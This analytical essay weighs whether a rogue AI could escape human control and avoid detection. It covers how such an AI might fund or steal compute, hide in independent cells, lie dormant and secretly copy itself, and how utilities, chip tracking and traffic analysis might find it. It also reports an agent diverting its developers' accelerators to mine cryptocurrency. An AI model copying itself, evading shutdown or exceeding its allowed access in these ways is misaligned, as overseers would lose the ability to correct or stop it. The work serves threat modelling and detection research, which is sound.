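Writing from a computer security perspective, Rohlf (2024) complained in *AI Replication* that predictions of AI copying itself out of control seldom considered how computers work or what they cost. An AI would need computing power, storage and memory, and Rohlf examined three ways it could get them.

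Rohlf first considered legitimate ways for an AI to earn money. It could write, program or collect the rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws, and a single large reward might cover several months of computing. Rohlf thought this income would probably pay for running the AI and adjusting its model for narrow purposes, but not for training new models.

Crime pays better. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, and cited estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. Steady income on that scale could in theory pay for training, but earning it would attract police and security researchers. Rohlf conceded that fear of arrest, which restrains human criminals to some extent, probably wouldn't restrain an AI.

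An AI could also avoid paying for computers by breaking into other people's. Rohlf compared this with computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. In the early internet, a worm could reach at least 10% of all connected computers within hours. Large outbreaks became less common because owners repaired flaws sooner, computers became less alike, and defenders learned to detect and neutralise worms as they spread. Attackers also came to prefer stealth, and worms are conspicuous because they repeat the same pattern. Rohlf also noted that an AI would find it hard to study distant systems it could not see inside. He judged autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

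Part of that judgement is out of date. It relied on 2024 models being unable to find and exploit flaws well enough, but by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's test agents had broken into a real company. The history of worms is still relevant to detection, because a program that spreads by repeating itself gives defenders a pattern to learn, though an AI that varied its methods would give them less to learn from.

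A later argument about money is more pessimistic about a rogue AI's prospects. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* imagines freely available AI agents that earn enough to pay for their own computing and that nobody can contain. A commenter replied that their survival would depend on the price of their labour relative to competitors. Companies buy computing, storage and electricity in bulk and already have customers, so any firm could start another AI worker for less than an independent copy would pay to keep running. Turning to crime would not help much, because cartels and intelligence agencies could run their own models with similar advantages. Rohlf had expected a rogue AI to cover its costs through legitimate work, but if the commenter is right, competition would eventually make even that difficult.

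A rogue AI may be harder to find if it steals computing instead of paying for it. Ngo thought the crimes a rogue AI might commit for money would be hard to stop, but that its payments for computing would be relatively easy to stop. However, an AI that can't earn enough to pay for computing has more reason to steal it, which leaves no payments to stop. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory demonstration of a worm that runs openly available models on the machines it compromises. Theft also leaves traces, but the victim who could see them may not be looking.

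### How supporters have narrowed the view

Supporters restated the argument in 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion and the worm demonstration, relying less on rent and more on the value of the hardware. They argue that the accelerators that run the largest models are so expensive that their owners have good reason to notice when something else is using them. A company that found its data centre hijacked would probably switch it off, reset everything and restart it. A more careful AI might take only a small fraction of the machines' time, but it would then stay small.

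One supporter forecast that rogue agents would never control more than 1% of the world's AI inference capacity. An operation at that limit would still be very large. The supporter made exceptions for cases where AI companies neglected their own security or regulators prevented them from using their best models for defence.

Supporters also concede that smaller models can run on home and office computers, which are less closely guarded. They argue that these models would struggle once defenders had used stronger ones to find and fix security flaws. A security practitioner in the discussion doubted this, and estimated that a targeted attack by a moderately skilled criminal group would breach at least two in three companies within a few weeks. The practitioner mostly sees companies already in trouble and tried to allow for that, but the figure is still a personal impression. If it is roughly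 right, many machines will remain open to weaker models for some time after better defences exist.

In 2024, Ngo limited his argument to AI of about human ability or slightly above it. He said that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could evade detection, keep improving and deceive the police at the same time. Its hardware would still draw power and its suppliers would still have records, but it might be able to keep anyone from realizing what this evidence meant. Ngo did not say how far above human ability an AI would have to be for his argument to fail.

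## The view that a rogue AI is harder to find

Hjalmar Wijk wrote a long reply to Ngo's claim that a rogue AI would be constantly fighting off detection, listed on the forum LessWrong in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*. Wijk works on threat modelling and risk assessment at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do without human help. He thought such systems might be difficult to shut down completely, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which he wrote "seem to be very difficult to fully eliminate" even when their opponents devote great resources to it.

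### Untracked chips and separate cells

Wijk assumes the AI already has money, and asks whether the world could keep it from getting accelerators, stop it from installing them, or find it afterwards. He thinks an AI of about human ability might get past all three.

Nobody tracks most of the world's accelerators, which are in gaming computers as well as data centres, and many sellers ask their customers for very little information. Another participant had rented three servers with eight accelerators each the week before, without any identity check. Wijk thought it would take an absurd effort to stop a rogue AI from obtaining any accelerators at all. Even if the United States and its allies confiscated many gaming chips, another country might keep looser rules, perhaps to attract AI specialists who disliked the strict ones. That country would give a rogue AI the kind of refuge that has helped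 many insurgents survive.

Wijk expected that some companies would rent out space for the machines without asking many questions. He also thought an installation used only for inference would need so little power that investigators would find it very hard to trace. He imagined dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security arrangements, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the others.

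The more independent the cells are, the more protection they would provide. A search with a 95% chance of finding each cell has only a 0.6% chance of finding all of 100 independent cells. If there is also a 30% chance that the cells share a mistake that exposes them all, the chance of finding every cell rises to about 30%. Copies of one model may well share mistakes, because they have the same training.

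On the other hand, leaders of covert human groups have trouble supervising members who want different things, and a rogue AI might have less of this problem because its copies share the same training. Copies with different instructions can still pursue different goals. In one exercise about future AI, the player in charge of the AIs often made systems with different instructions conflict with each other.

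The comparison with insurgents is only partly convincing. In Lyall and Wilson's data, most insurgencies after the First World War avoided defeat, but a border or their neighbours' silence often protected them. A rogue AI would have no neighbours in that sense, though it might get some of the same cover from suppliers who don't ask questions, such as a landlord who never asks what his tenant's servers are doing. But villagers often keep quiet out of sympathy or fear, and the landlord may have no such reason to refuse to help investigators.

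### How small a cell could be

The argument also needs cells small enough to escape notice, and the strongest models might be too large for that. One participant in the discussion supposed that a model's weights could take up 5 terabytes even when compressed, and would need eight to twelve servers with eight accelerators each. Wijk roughly calculated that for a model of about 10 terabytes, spread over 20 such servers, an ordinary data-centre connection between them would be borderline. Each running copy would use 160 accelerators, so a hundred cells would need 16,000. A rogue AI could have many small cells or a very large model, but having both would take hardware on a scale that both sides expect people to notice.

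These were guesses about model sizes. The cybersecurity director whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed put the minimum for a frontier system at eight to sixteen GPUs, a tenth or less of Wijk's figure. Hardware needs may also fall. A contributor to another discussion argued that a dangerous AI will eventually run on machines so small that nobody could monitor them all, unless progress in chips and algorithms stops first. The contributor was unsure by a factor of about 1,000 how large such an AI would be, which alone would make the date uncertain by about ten years if efficiency doubled every year.

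### What Wijk does not claim

Wijk claims only that in a world like that of 2024, governments might fail to shut down rogue AIs completely, even with a concerted effort. He doesn't expect rogue AIs to get hold of 5% of the world's GPUs, or as many as a well-funded company has. He also doesn't claim that an AI able to stay hidden could take over or even do significant damage. He thinks that would probably take much greater abilities, far more resources, or a role people had already given it, for example in the military.

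Wijk concluded from this that if developers can show that a model lacks the security skills to avoid an easy shutdown, they have a fairly strong argument that it poses no threat as an independent agent. Another participant pointed out that the same model might still use the access its developer had given it to cause serious problems, and Wijk agreed that he had first put the claim too broadly. Tests can also measure how well a model can copy itself. The seven models that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on could not yet do every part of this.

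### Copies and dormancy

Segerie makes a stronger claim than Wijk. He argues that once an AI can earn enough to support itself, copy itself and adapt to avoid shutdown, it will probably be too late to remove it, because it could spread again after surviving in just one place. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, because a copy might lie dormant on somebody's computer, or a person who had kept the weights might start the model again. Shutting down the internet would eventually starve cities, whose supplies depend on it. He compares such an AI to an endemic virus, whose numbers level off without reaching zero.

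Segerie makes an exception for early versions, which he expects to be "very dumb". People could probably stop those if they became disruptive enough, though he isn't sure society would respond any better than it did to Covid.

The argument depends on the fact that software, unlike a person, can be copied. When soldiers capture a fighter, his movement loses his skills, memory and contacts, and has to recruit and train someone else. When investigators seize a computer with a rogue AI on it, a copy elsewhere still has everything the model learned in training, and can have the same notes if the copies share them. The AI can replace a destroyed copy in the time it takes to transfer the file and start it. Because the AI has no body, investigators also cannot jail it or record its face or fingerprints at a checkpoint.

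The authorities also could not expect to intimidate the remaining copies of a rogue AI by destroying some of them, so they would lose much of the deterrent effect that Kalyvas attributes to selective force. They might still deter the people and companies that host the AI.

Copying has one advantage for the searchers, however, because unmodified copies of a model all contain the same weights. Investigators who seize one copy can study it to learn what to look for on other machines, whereas a captured fighter's fingerprints identify only him. The seized copy would be a less reliable guide if the copies had changed since they separated. According to Smith and colleagues, officials and analysts in RAND's exercise on a global cyberattack wanted to study a captured copy to help find others. They also recognised that the government could see little of the AI's behaviour unless the owners of the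 affected networks told it what was happening.

Segerie expects the copies to change, because he thinks competition and attempts at removal would favour those that preserve themselves. He mentions a simulation of evolution in which playing dead was a way to avoid elimination. If he is right, searchers would tend to remove the conspicuous copies and leave the ones that are hardest to find. He gives a 60% probability that an AI able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown would start a gradual, irreversible loss of human control. Ngo considers the general argument from natural selection fairly weak. The argument requires copies that differ from one another and pass on their differences, because selection cannot act on identical copies.

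A rogue agent that relies on a company's model might not need to copy any weights. It could copy only its instructions and notes, which take up far less space, but the company could then cut off every copy it recognised. One writer expects misaligned agents to prefer running their own weights once they can, because they would then be much harder to shut down.

### Stored weights do nothing

One objection to the argument from dormancy is that stored weights do nothing until a person or another program runs them, whereas a fighter who has gone home can decide for himself when to dig up his rifle.

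Dormancy would let a rogue AI last longer without letting it do more. Suppose investigators have a 10% chance each month of finding an active copy and no chance of finding a dormant one. Over a year, they would have a 72% chance of finding a copy that ran the whole time and a 10% chance of finding one that ran for only one month, but the second copy would have done one-twelfth of the work. Either copy would average about ten months of activity before being found.

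This reply is weaker if all that matters is whether a copy survives. Stored weights draw no power and create no network traffic, so searchers would have to examine the disk itself. Even finding the file might prove little if a company has published the weights, because many people hold them lawfully and the file may not show that a rogue AI put it there. Finding stolen weights would be much stronger evidence.

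A copy may also keep running because nobody investigates a trace they have already seen. *Outlaw Code* imagines a case of "guerrilla bots" in which a careless person asks an AI to set up a server and the AI secretly rents a second one for a copy of itself. The person notices that the bill is twice what he expected but pays it anyway. The copy lasts until somebody discovers it or he stops renting the server. *Outlaw Code* treats this as much less harmful than an AI takeover.

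### The Washington exercise

David Krueger, an AI researcher, describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems help to build better ones and surpass human ability by the end of 2027. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. During the game an AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss, and the players responded by unplugging servers all over the world. This took them a few months, and they lost because by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

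Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes how such an exercise works. About a dozen people play characters such as the US president and the AI itself, and someone from the *AI 2027* team facilitates. Each half-hour round represents a few months. Adler played the AI. He rolled dice to determine its values and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He said his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be.

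The Washington result is therefore evidence of what informed people find plausible, since nobody in the room had to find a hidden program. Even the defeat rested partly on opinion, because the players largely agreed at the end that the surviving AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and find some way to expand. The outcome also depends on the assumptions. A player in two other exercises in the same series reported that humans won easily when a competent US government led an international pause, and that the AIs won easily when China had to lead the effort. In RAND's exercise, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to rogue agents, but Smith and colleagues had written the agents' worldwide spread into the scenario.

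In Krueger's story, the shutdown took months. *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that the delay could begin before anyone raised the alarm, because an AI smarter than people would have reason to hide its plans until it had escaped. By the time its operators noticed, it might be running in a data centre in a rogue state, or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Krueger adds that the players made their position worse by switching off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. But he is also uneasy about keeping those systems running, since that might mean giving them ever more power in case a rogue AI was hiding somewhere.

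### Where the two views part

Ngo and Wijk both expect people to notice large operations, and both think that AIs of about human ability would end up with far less hardware than the leading companies. They differ about small operations. Ngo argues that more labour makes a rogue AI easier to detect, but this is little help in finding one that doesn't grow. Wijk thinks that dozens or hundreds of small installations could survive a determined search, but he supports this with general observations about the chip market and with the history of insurgents and hackers. Neither had measurements of what a small installation looks like to an electricity supplier, a network operator or a bank.

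They also leave open how much a small rogue AI would matter. Ngo thinks it would fall behind and deserves less attention than other risks from AI. Segerie thinks any survivor could start a new outbreak. Another participant takes a middle position, doubting that self-copying AI would lead to an overall loss of control unless robots were also widespread, but fearing that it could do as much damage to the digital world as a major solar flare. People might then value old computers that had been offline since before the outbreak, because they could no longer trust the others.

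Krueger's exercise does not contradict Ngo, whose argument explicitly excluded superintelligence. But it shows that what investigators would have to do depends heavily on how much hardware an AI needs to be dangerous. If it needs a lot, limiting its size may be enough, and a few undiscovered copies would be a nuisance. If it can run on a few computers, investigators would have to find every copy.

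## Do hardware, workloads and electricity give it away?

Wijk thought an installation used only for inference would draw too little power for investigators to trace, while Ngo thought growth would expose a rogue AI. Manufacturers' specifications and the record of other searches for hidden computers allow rough estimates for both claims.

### One server, a thousand servers and a giant data centre

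NVIDIA, the leading maker of accelerators, sells a server, the DGX H100, that contains eight H100 chips and draws at most 10.2 kilowatts (kW). It weighs 130 kilograms, and its fans move about 31 cubic metres of air a minute. Running at full power for a 30-day month, it would use about 7,300 kilowatt-hours (kWh), roughly eight times as much as an average American home. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, so the room would need as much cooling as one with five large electric heaters running day and night.

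One such server can run a strong model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in the server's 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory with some room for the working data that inference needs. At eight bits each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes and would need the server's successor. According to NVIDIA, the successor has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and the same maximum power, so its owner could run a bigger model without using more electricity. NVIDIA also sells a desktop computer for models of up to 200 billion parameters, and an electricity supplier would have very little chance of picking it out.

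A thousand of the eight-chip servers would draw about 10 megawatts (MW). By comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 946 MW. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, knew of no larger site in September 2026, but by November Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken Colossus 2 with about 1,037 MW.

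| | One server | A thousand servers | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 10 kW | 10 MW | 946 MW |
| Roughly equal to | 8 American homes | 8,000 American homes | More than the city of San Diego |
| Electricity utility | Sees a high load for a house, but an ordinary one for a restaurant | Has to plan the connection | Has to plan years ahead |
| Landlord | May notice heat, noise or new wiring on a visit | Knows that the tenant runs a data centre | Not applicable |
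| Satellite | Shows nothing useful | Shows cooling equipment, if someone knows where to look | Shows the whole site and its construction |

Nobody could assemble the thousand servers unnoticed. The servers and their building would cost nearly $400 million at the average of $38 billion per gigawatt given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Cooling could raise the total load to about 14 MW. The seller, the builder and the utility would all know about the site, though not necessarily who was behind it.

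### What satellites miss

Epoch AI's researchers recognise a data centre from the air by its combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and a nearby electricity substation. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate the power inside. For one Google building in Omaha, this gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they at first misidentified the type of cooling and got an impossible 1.5 GW. They believe that about 80% of their power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for Colossus 2 means a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW.

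These methods work best on large sites. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 MW, ten times the size of the thousand-server example, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Part of the gap exists because the database deliberately concentrates on American sites that opened in 2024 or later. Some buildings are also hard to assess from outside. For example, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of accelerators.

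Even a perfect view of the building would not show who was using it. Epoch AI often can't tell which company rents a site or how much of it the company rents. A thousand rogue servers inside Colossus 2 would use about 1% of its power, far less than the margin of error, so only the operator's own records could expose a rogue AI there.

Known companies own most of the hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the January 2026 total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100 chips. The other 29% would fill about 540,000 eight-chip servers. If one of those servers ran a rogue AI, the base rate would be one in 540,000, compared with one in 2,000 for the fighters in the imaginary city.

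A rogue AI with 1% of the world's capacity, the most that one supporter of Ngo's view forecast, would have about 150,000 H100s drawing 190 MW. A single site that size would be large enough for Epoch AI to look for, but the same chips could be spread across small sites in almost 19,000 separate servers.

### Malaysia's search for hidden miners

Malaysia has spent years looking for computers that people are trying to hide. Bitcoin miners run racks of specialised machines that compete to earn coins by performing calculations. This is legal in Malaysia if they pay their electricity bills and taxes, but many steal electricity by tapping the lines of the national utility, Tenaga Nasional (TNB), which first discovered such theft in 2018.

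The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that look for unexpected heat over rows of shops and abandoned houses, and police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents also helped by complaining of strange bird noises, which turned out to be recordings that miners were playing to cover the roar of their machines.

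TNB also installs meters on neighbourhood transformers and compares the electricity they deliver with the total recorded by customers' meters. Suppose a transformer serves 100 homes that each use 400 kWh a month. If a miner with a bypassed meter takes another 37,000 kWh, the transformer will deliver nearly twice as much as TNB can bill for. The Star's *Tenaga Nasional incurs losses of RM4.6bil from crypto power theft* (2025) reports that TNB also uses a database of suspected premises and their owners and tenants to decide where to inspect.

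These methods have found many illegal mining sites. Eng reports in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* that, according to the energy ministry, 13,827 premises illegally used electricity for mining between 2020 and August 2025, costing TNB RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion. Bernama, the national news agency, reports that detected cases rose every year, from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, citing a parliamentary answer about transformer and smart meters. The minister credited the technology, but more meters or more theft could have produced the same rise. Nobody knows how many miners TNB has missed.

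The time it took to find the miners varied widely. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) describes a group that police and TNB caught after it had operated for about a month in three houses and a shop. In Malaysiakini's *Rumah jadi lombong Bitcoin, pemilik buntu dituntut RM100,000*, one landlord says he suspected nothing for six months, and another says he suspected nothing for two years. Both tenants paid their rent on time, and both landlords learned of the mining when TNB wrote to demand money. The landlords had a reason to claim ignorance, since TNB was holding them liable, but their account is believable. The first landlord had met his tenant only once. Other miners moved into a largely empty shopping mall in early 2022 and left by early 2025, after a TikTok video of their machines went viral.

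The four premises in Johor cost TNB about RM17,000 each in a month. Two houses that inspectors visited in Kuantan cost it the same, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). Across all 13,827 premises, the loss averaged about RM330,000 each. So either a typical site ran for about 19 months before anyone stopped it, or many sites were much bigger than these houses, as some certainly were.

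The campaign shows that a utility with a strong motive can find thousands of hidden installations, many of them in ordinary houses. That supports Ngo's view, but there are two reasons to expect less success against a rogue AI.

The first is size. At about RM0.45 per kWh, close to Malaysia's average tariff, a loss of RM17,000 a month means the houses were drawing about 50 kW, as much power as five of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers.

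The second is theft. Transformer meters reveal electricity that nobody has paid for. A server on a properly metered supply adds the same amount to the transformer's reading and the customer's, so there is no gap to investigate. TNB loses money to miners, but it would earn about RM3,300 a month from such a server. To find one, TNB would have to look for a load that is unusually high and steady for the type of building, and a bakery or a shop full of freezers might also fit.

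A raid would achieve more against a rogue AI than it does against cryptocurrency miners. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) counts 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, which yielded 75,578 machines but 629 arrests, or about one arrest for every five raids. The people who run the mines mostly get away and can buy new machines. A rogue AI runs on the machines themselves, so police who found a room of servers with nobody in it would still have caught that copy.

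### Mining on compromised machines

Criminals also mine on computers they have broken into, and researchers have become fairly good at recognising this. In *MineSweeper* (2018), Konoth and colleagues searched the million most popular websites for code that secretly mined cryptocurrency in visitors' browsers, and found it on 1,735 of them. They looked for the cryptographic calculations that mining code repeats constantly. Criminals can rename or scramble the code, but it still has to do those calculations to earn coins.

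AI inference has no signature that narrow. It mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and accelerators do the same for chatbots, film studios and weather models. A scanner that flagged these calculations would flag nearly every accelerator in use.

The owner of a compromised machine has good reason to investigate if her accelerators are busy at night when she has given them no work. But in a company that runs AI around the clock, the extra work may be hard to notice. When an experimental agent called ROME diverted its developers' accelerators to mine cryptocurrency, they found out through firewall alerts.

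### Smuggled chips

Investigators might avoid this problem if they could track accelerators from the factory. The United States has a strong interest in doing so because it restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

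The United States was trying to control these chips, yet researchers still could not estimate the number missing to within a factor of ten. Even the lowest estimate is enough chips to fill 1,250 eight-chip servers.

Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from prosecutions and from reporters who talked to traders. Physical tracking has not been the main source. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a Texas company had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips using false paperwork. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, Malaysia's trade minister acknowledged in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad, so those chips had a lawful buyer and a known address on paper.

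Smuggling is imperfect evidence about a rogue AI. Smugglers are people with business contacts and vehicles, and their customers are in a country whose government has little reason to help American investigators. A rogue AI would need human helpers to move chips, and it might face governments that were all trying to find it. But smuggling does show that in 2024 thousands of accelerators could be moved without alerting regulators.

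### Location checks in late 2026

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments monitor chip shipments, keep inventories of chips and require chips to report their location. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider the software for this a manageable technical problem. They expect enforcement to be harder, including checking that owners have destroyed obsolete chips.

A trusted computer can check a chip's location by sending it a request that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

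NVIDIA said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress earlier that year, proposed requiring location checks for exported chips. Malaysia's government wants a less technical measure, a law that would make data-centre operators disclose how many accelerators they import, how much power they use, where they are and who their large customers are. The minister did not say whether operators would also have to report serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* reports that 55 of the 117 data centres Malaysia has approved are already running.

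Comparing the number of declared chips with electricity use would catch only crude fraud. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a newer B200 at 1,000, but either may draw less. In NVIDIA's eight-chip server, the accelerators account for only 5.6 of its 10.2 kW. Tom's Hardware concludes that it is virtually impossible to work out how many accelerators a building contains from its power use alone.

Location checks would be useful against a rogue AI that had obtained smuggled or stolen chips, but not against one that was using someone else's chips without moving them.

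### What a provider can infer from a workload

A cloud provider can measure how hard each accelerator is working, how much memory and power it uses, and how much data passes between machines without reading the customer's files. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of accelerators near full load for weeks. They exchange results at regular intervals, so their power use rises and falls together. Inference usually runs on smaller groups of chips, and its load varies with incoming requests.

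Researchers have tried to automate this kind of judgement. In 2022, Tang and colleagues at MIT released usage records from computing jobs whose contents were known, so that others could test whether a program can identify the type of neural network from the records alone. Studies like this usually report accuracy, the share of jobs that the program labels correctly.

Even a highly accurate workload classifier would be of limited help in finding a rogue AI, because it separates inference from other work, and the provider needs to separate authorised inference from unauthorised inference. A provider might have 100,000 accounts, half of which run inference, with 10 of those belonging to a rogue AI. A perfect classifier would pick out all 50,000 inference accounts, and one in 5,000 of them would be rogue. A classifier that mislabelled 5% of accounts in each direction would also pick out 50,000,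 including nine or ten of the rogue ones, so removing every error would barely improve the search.

Research on verifying international agreements about AI has a similar limitation. Most proposals aim to detect large training runs that a government has promised not to carry out. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors would compare with the training its developer declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several. A rogue AI that only ran inference on a few servers would not break the kind of limit these methods enforce.

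Such an agreement could still help indirectly. If every owner had to declare accelerators and their uses, inspectors could look for any accelerator running without a declaration instead of trying to recognise a rogue AI from its workload. The innocent bakery's electricity use would still confuse the utility, but a lawful data centre would be on the list. This would work only for installations large enough for the rules to cover, and rules that covered single servers would also apply to a great many universities and small companies.

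### An espionage campaign that the provider could see

A company that runs the model itself can also read the requests. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. It investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations under attack. In November it published its findings about the group behind the accounts, which it called GTG-1002. It believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

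The group had aimed the agent at about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. It told the model it was a security firm doing legitimate tests, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for only a few decisions per attack. At its peak the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace human hackers could not have matched.

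People were directing GTG-1002, so it was not a rogue AI. Conditions for detecting it were about as good as searchers could hope for, because Anthropic owned the model, had the text of the requests and could close the accounts at once. Anthropic still took ten days to work out the extent of the campaign, and some break-ins had succeeded by then. The data centre's electricity meter would have shown nothing odd, because the servers were doing their usual work.

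If the group had been running an openly published model on its own server, no company would have had those requests to read.

### What a fighter consumes

The fighter's physical needs are far smaller. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses about 116 watts, so the eight-chip server uses as much power as nearly ninety people. The fighter also needs nothing unusual. He eats what his family eats and sleeps where they sleep, so a soldier who inspected the kitchen would learn very little.

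Governments have sometimes made food a signature of insurgents anyway. During the Malayan insurgency, the British rationed and guarded rice to starve guerrillas out of the jungle. This put pressure on fighters who lived apart from the population and needed villagers to carry supplies to them, but it was much less useful against insurgents who ate at home.

In this respect a rogue AI is clearly easier to find than insurgents are, though a single server gives searchers much less evidence than a large site does.

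### A trial that could settle the dispute

Ngo and Wijk disagree about small installations, and a utility could test who is right. It could place, say, 50 eight-chip servers in ordinary houses, shops and offices, with the electricity bills paid, and have them run inference for a year. Its inspectors would know about the trial but not where the servers were, and would try to find them using only their usual meter data and inspection powers.

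They would first record the share of servers they found each month. If they found none in a year, the 600 server-months of searching would imply, with 95% confidence, a detection rate below about 0.5% a month. At that rate, Wijk's hundred cells could lose a few members a year and easily replace them. A rate of 20% or 30% a month would support Ngo's view, because a rogue AI would have to replace a large part of its hardware every month just to stay the same size.

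The second result would be the number of innocent premises the inspectors visited. In a district with a million premises, a test that wrongly flagged 0.1% would send them to 1,000 innocent ones, such as bakeries, workshops and homes with heated swimming pools. Malaysia has carried out about 58 mining raids a month since 2022, and at that pace visiting the false leads alone would take about 17 months.

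## Does network traffic give it away?

A server whose electricity use looks like an ordinary business's may still have to exchange data with other machines. Encryption hides most of that data from outsiders. With Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption protocol for web traffic, only the two computers at either end can read a message. An internet provider between them can still see both computers' addresses, the size and timing of every packet of data, and the total volume. Phone metadata gave analysts similar information about insurgents, and it was most useful when the analysts already had a suspect's number.

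### What encryption leaves visible

Traffic from language models reveals more than most other traffic. TLS encryption makes a message longer by a fixed amount, so an observer can work out its original length. A language model writes one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Suppose a reply begins "The bank is closed", each word is one token, and encryption adds 100 bytes to each. The observer sees packets of 103, 104, 102 and 106 bytes, with a short pause before each.

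In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such patterns reveal what a conversation is about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They asked each of 28 commercial models every version 100 times, and also asked it 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question that the programs had not seen.

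They scored the programs on a scale where 100% means the program ranked every conversation about money laundering above every conversation about something else. For 17 of the 28 models, the best program scored at least 97%. The lowest score, for one of Amazon's models, was 71%.

The test data contained almost as many conversations about money laundering as about everything else, which no real network would. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, meaning a conversation about money laundering. They projected no false positives for 17 models if the program had to catch only 5% to 20% of the targets. If it had to catch half, they projected no false positives for only eight models. For several others, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, about nine flags in ten would be wrong.

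The perfect results are less certain than they look. The published percentages are consistent with a test on about 2,300 unrelated conversations, in which a single false positive was enough to spoil the projection. Even with no false positives in 2,300 conversations, the true rate could be as high as 0.13%. If a program had that false positive rate and caught a fifth of the targets, it would produce about 64 false positives for each correct flag when unrelated conversations outnumbered targets 10,000 to one. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their projections conservatively because they were extrapolating. They also expect an eavesdropper with more training data, or with several conversations from the same person, to do better.

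The researchers consider the leak a privacy threat, for example if a government wants to know who is discussing dissent, and they reported it to the providers. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random padding to replies, which lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9% in a test on one model. The padding protects ordinary users, but it also leaves less information for anyone searching the same network for a rogue AI.

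### From topics to agents

A searcher would want to know which model or agent is running more than what it is discussing. *NetEcho* (2025) reviews earlier research that found each model produces tokens at a characteristic rhythm, stable enough for an observer to tell models apart by timing alone.

Agents should be easier to recognise than chatbots, because they work through a series of steps and use outside tools. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that this behaviour leaves recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of encrypted traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that a method called AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866 when identifying which agent had produced a stretch of traffic. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets caught, and its maximum is 1.

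Groups of agents also reveal themselves by how they coordinate. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that a program identified a group's task about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Without packet sizes or data volume, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time. The method also worked when the observer could see only some of the agents' connections, as a single network operator usually would.

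These programs choose from a list of agents or tasks that researchers recorded beforehand, and nobody has recorded a rogue AI at large. At best, a searcher could look for traffic that resembles an agent's but matches no known product. The agents that many small companies build for themselves would also fit that description.

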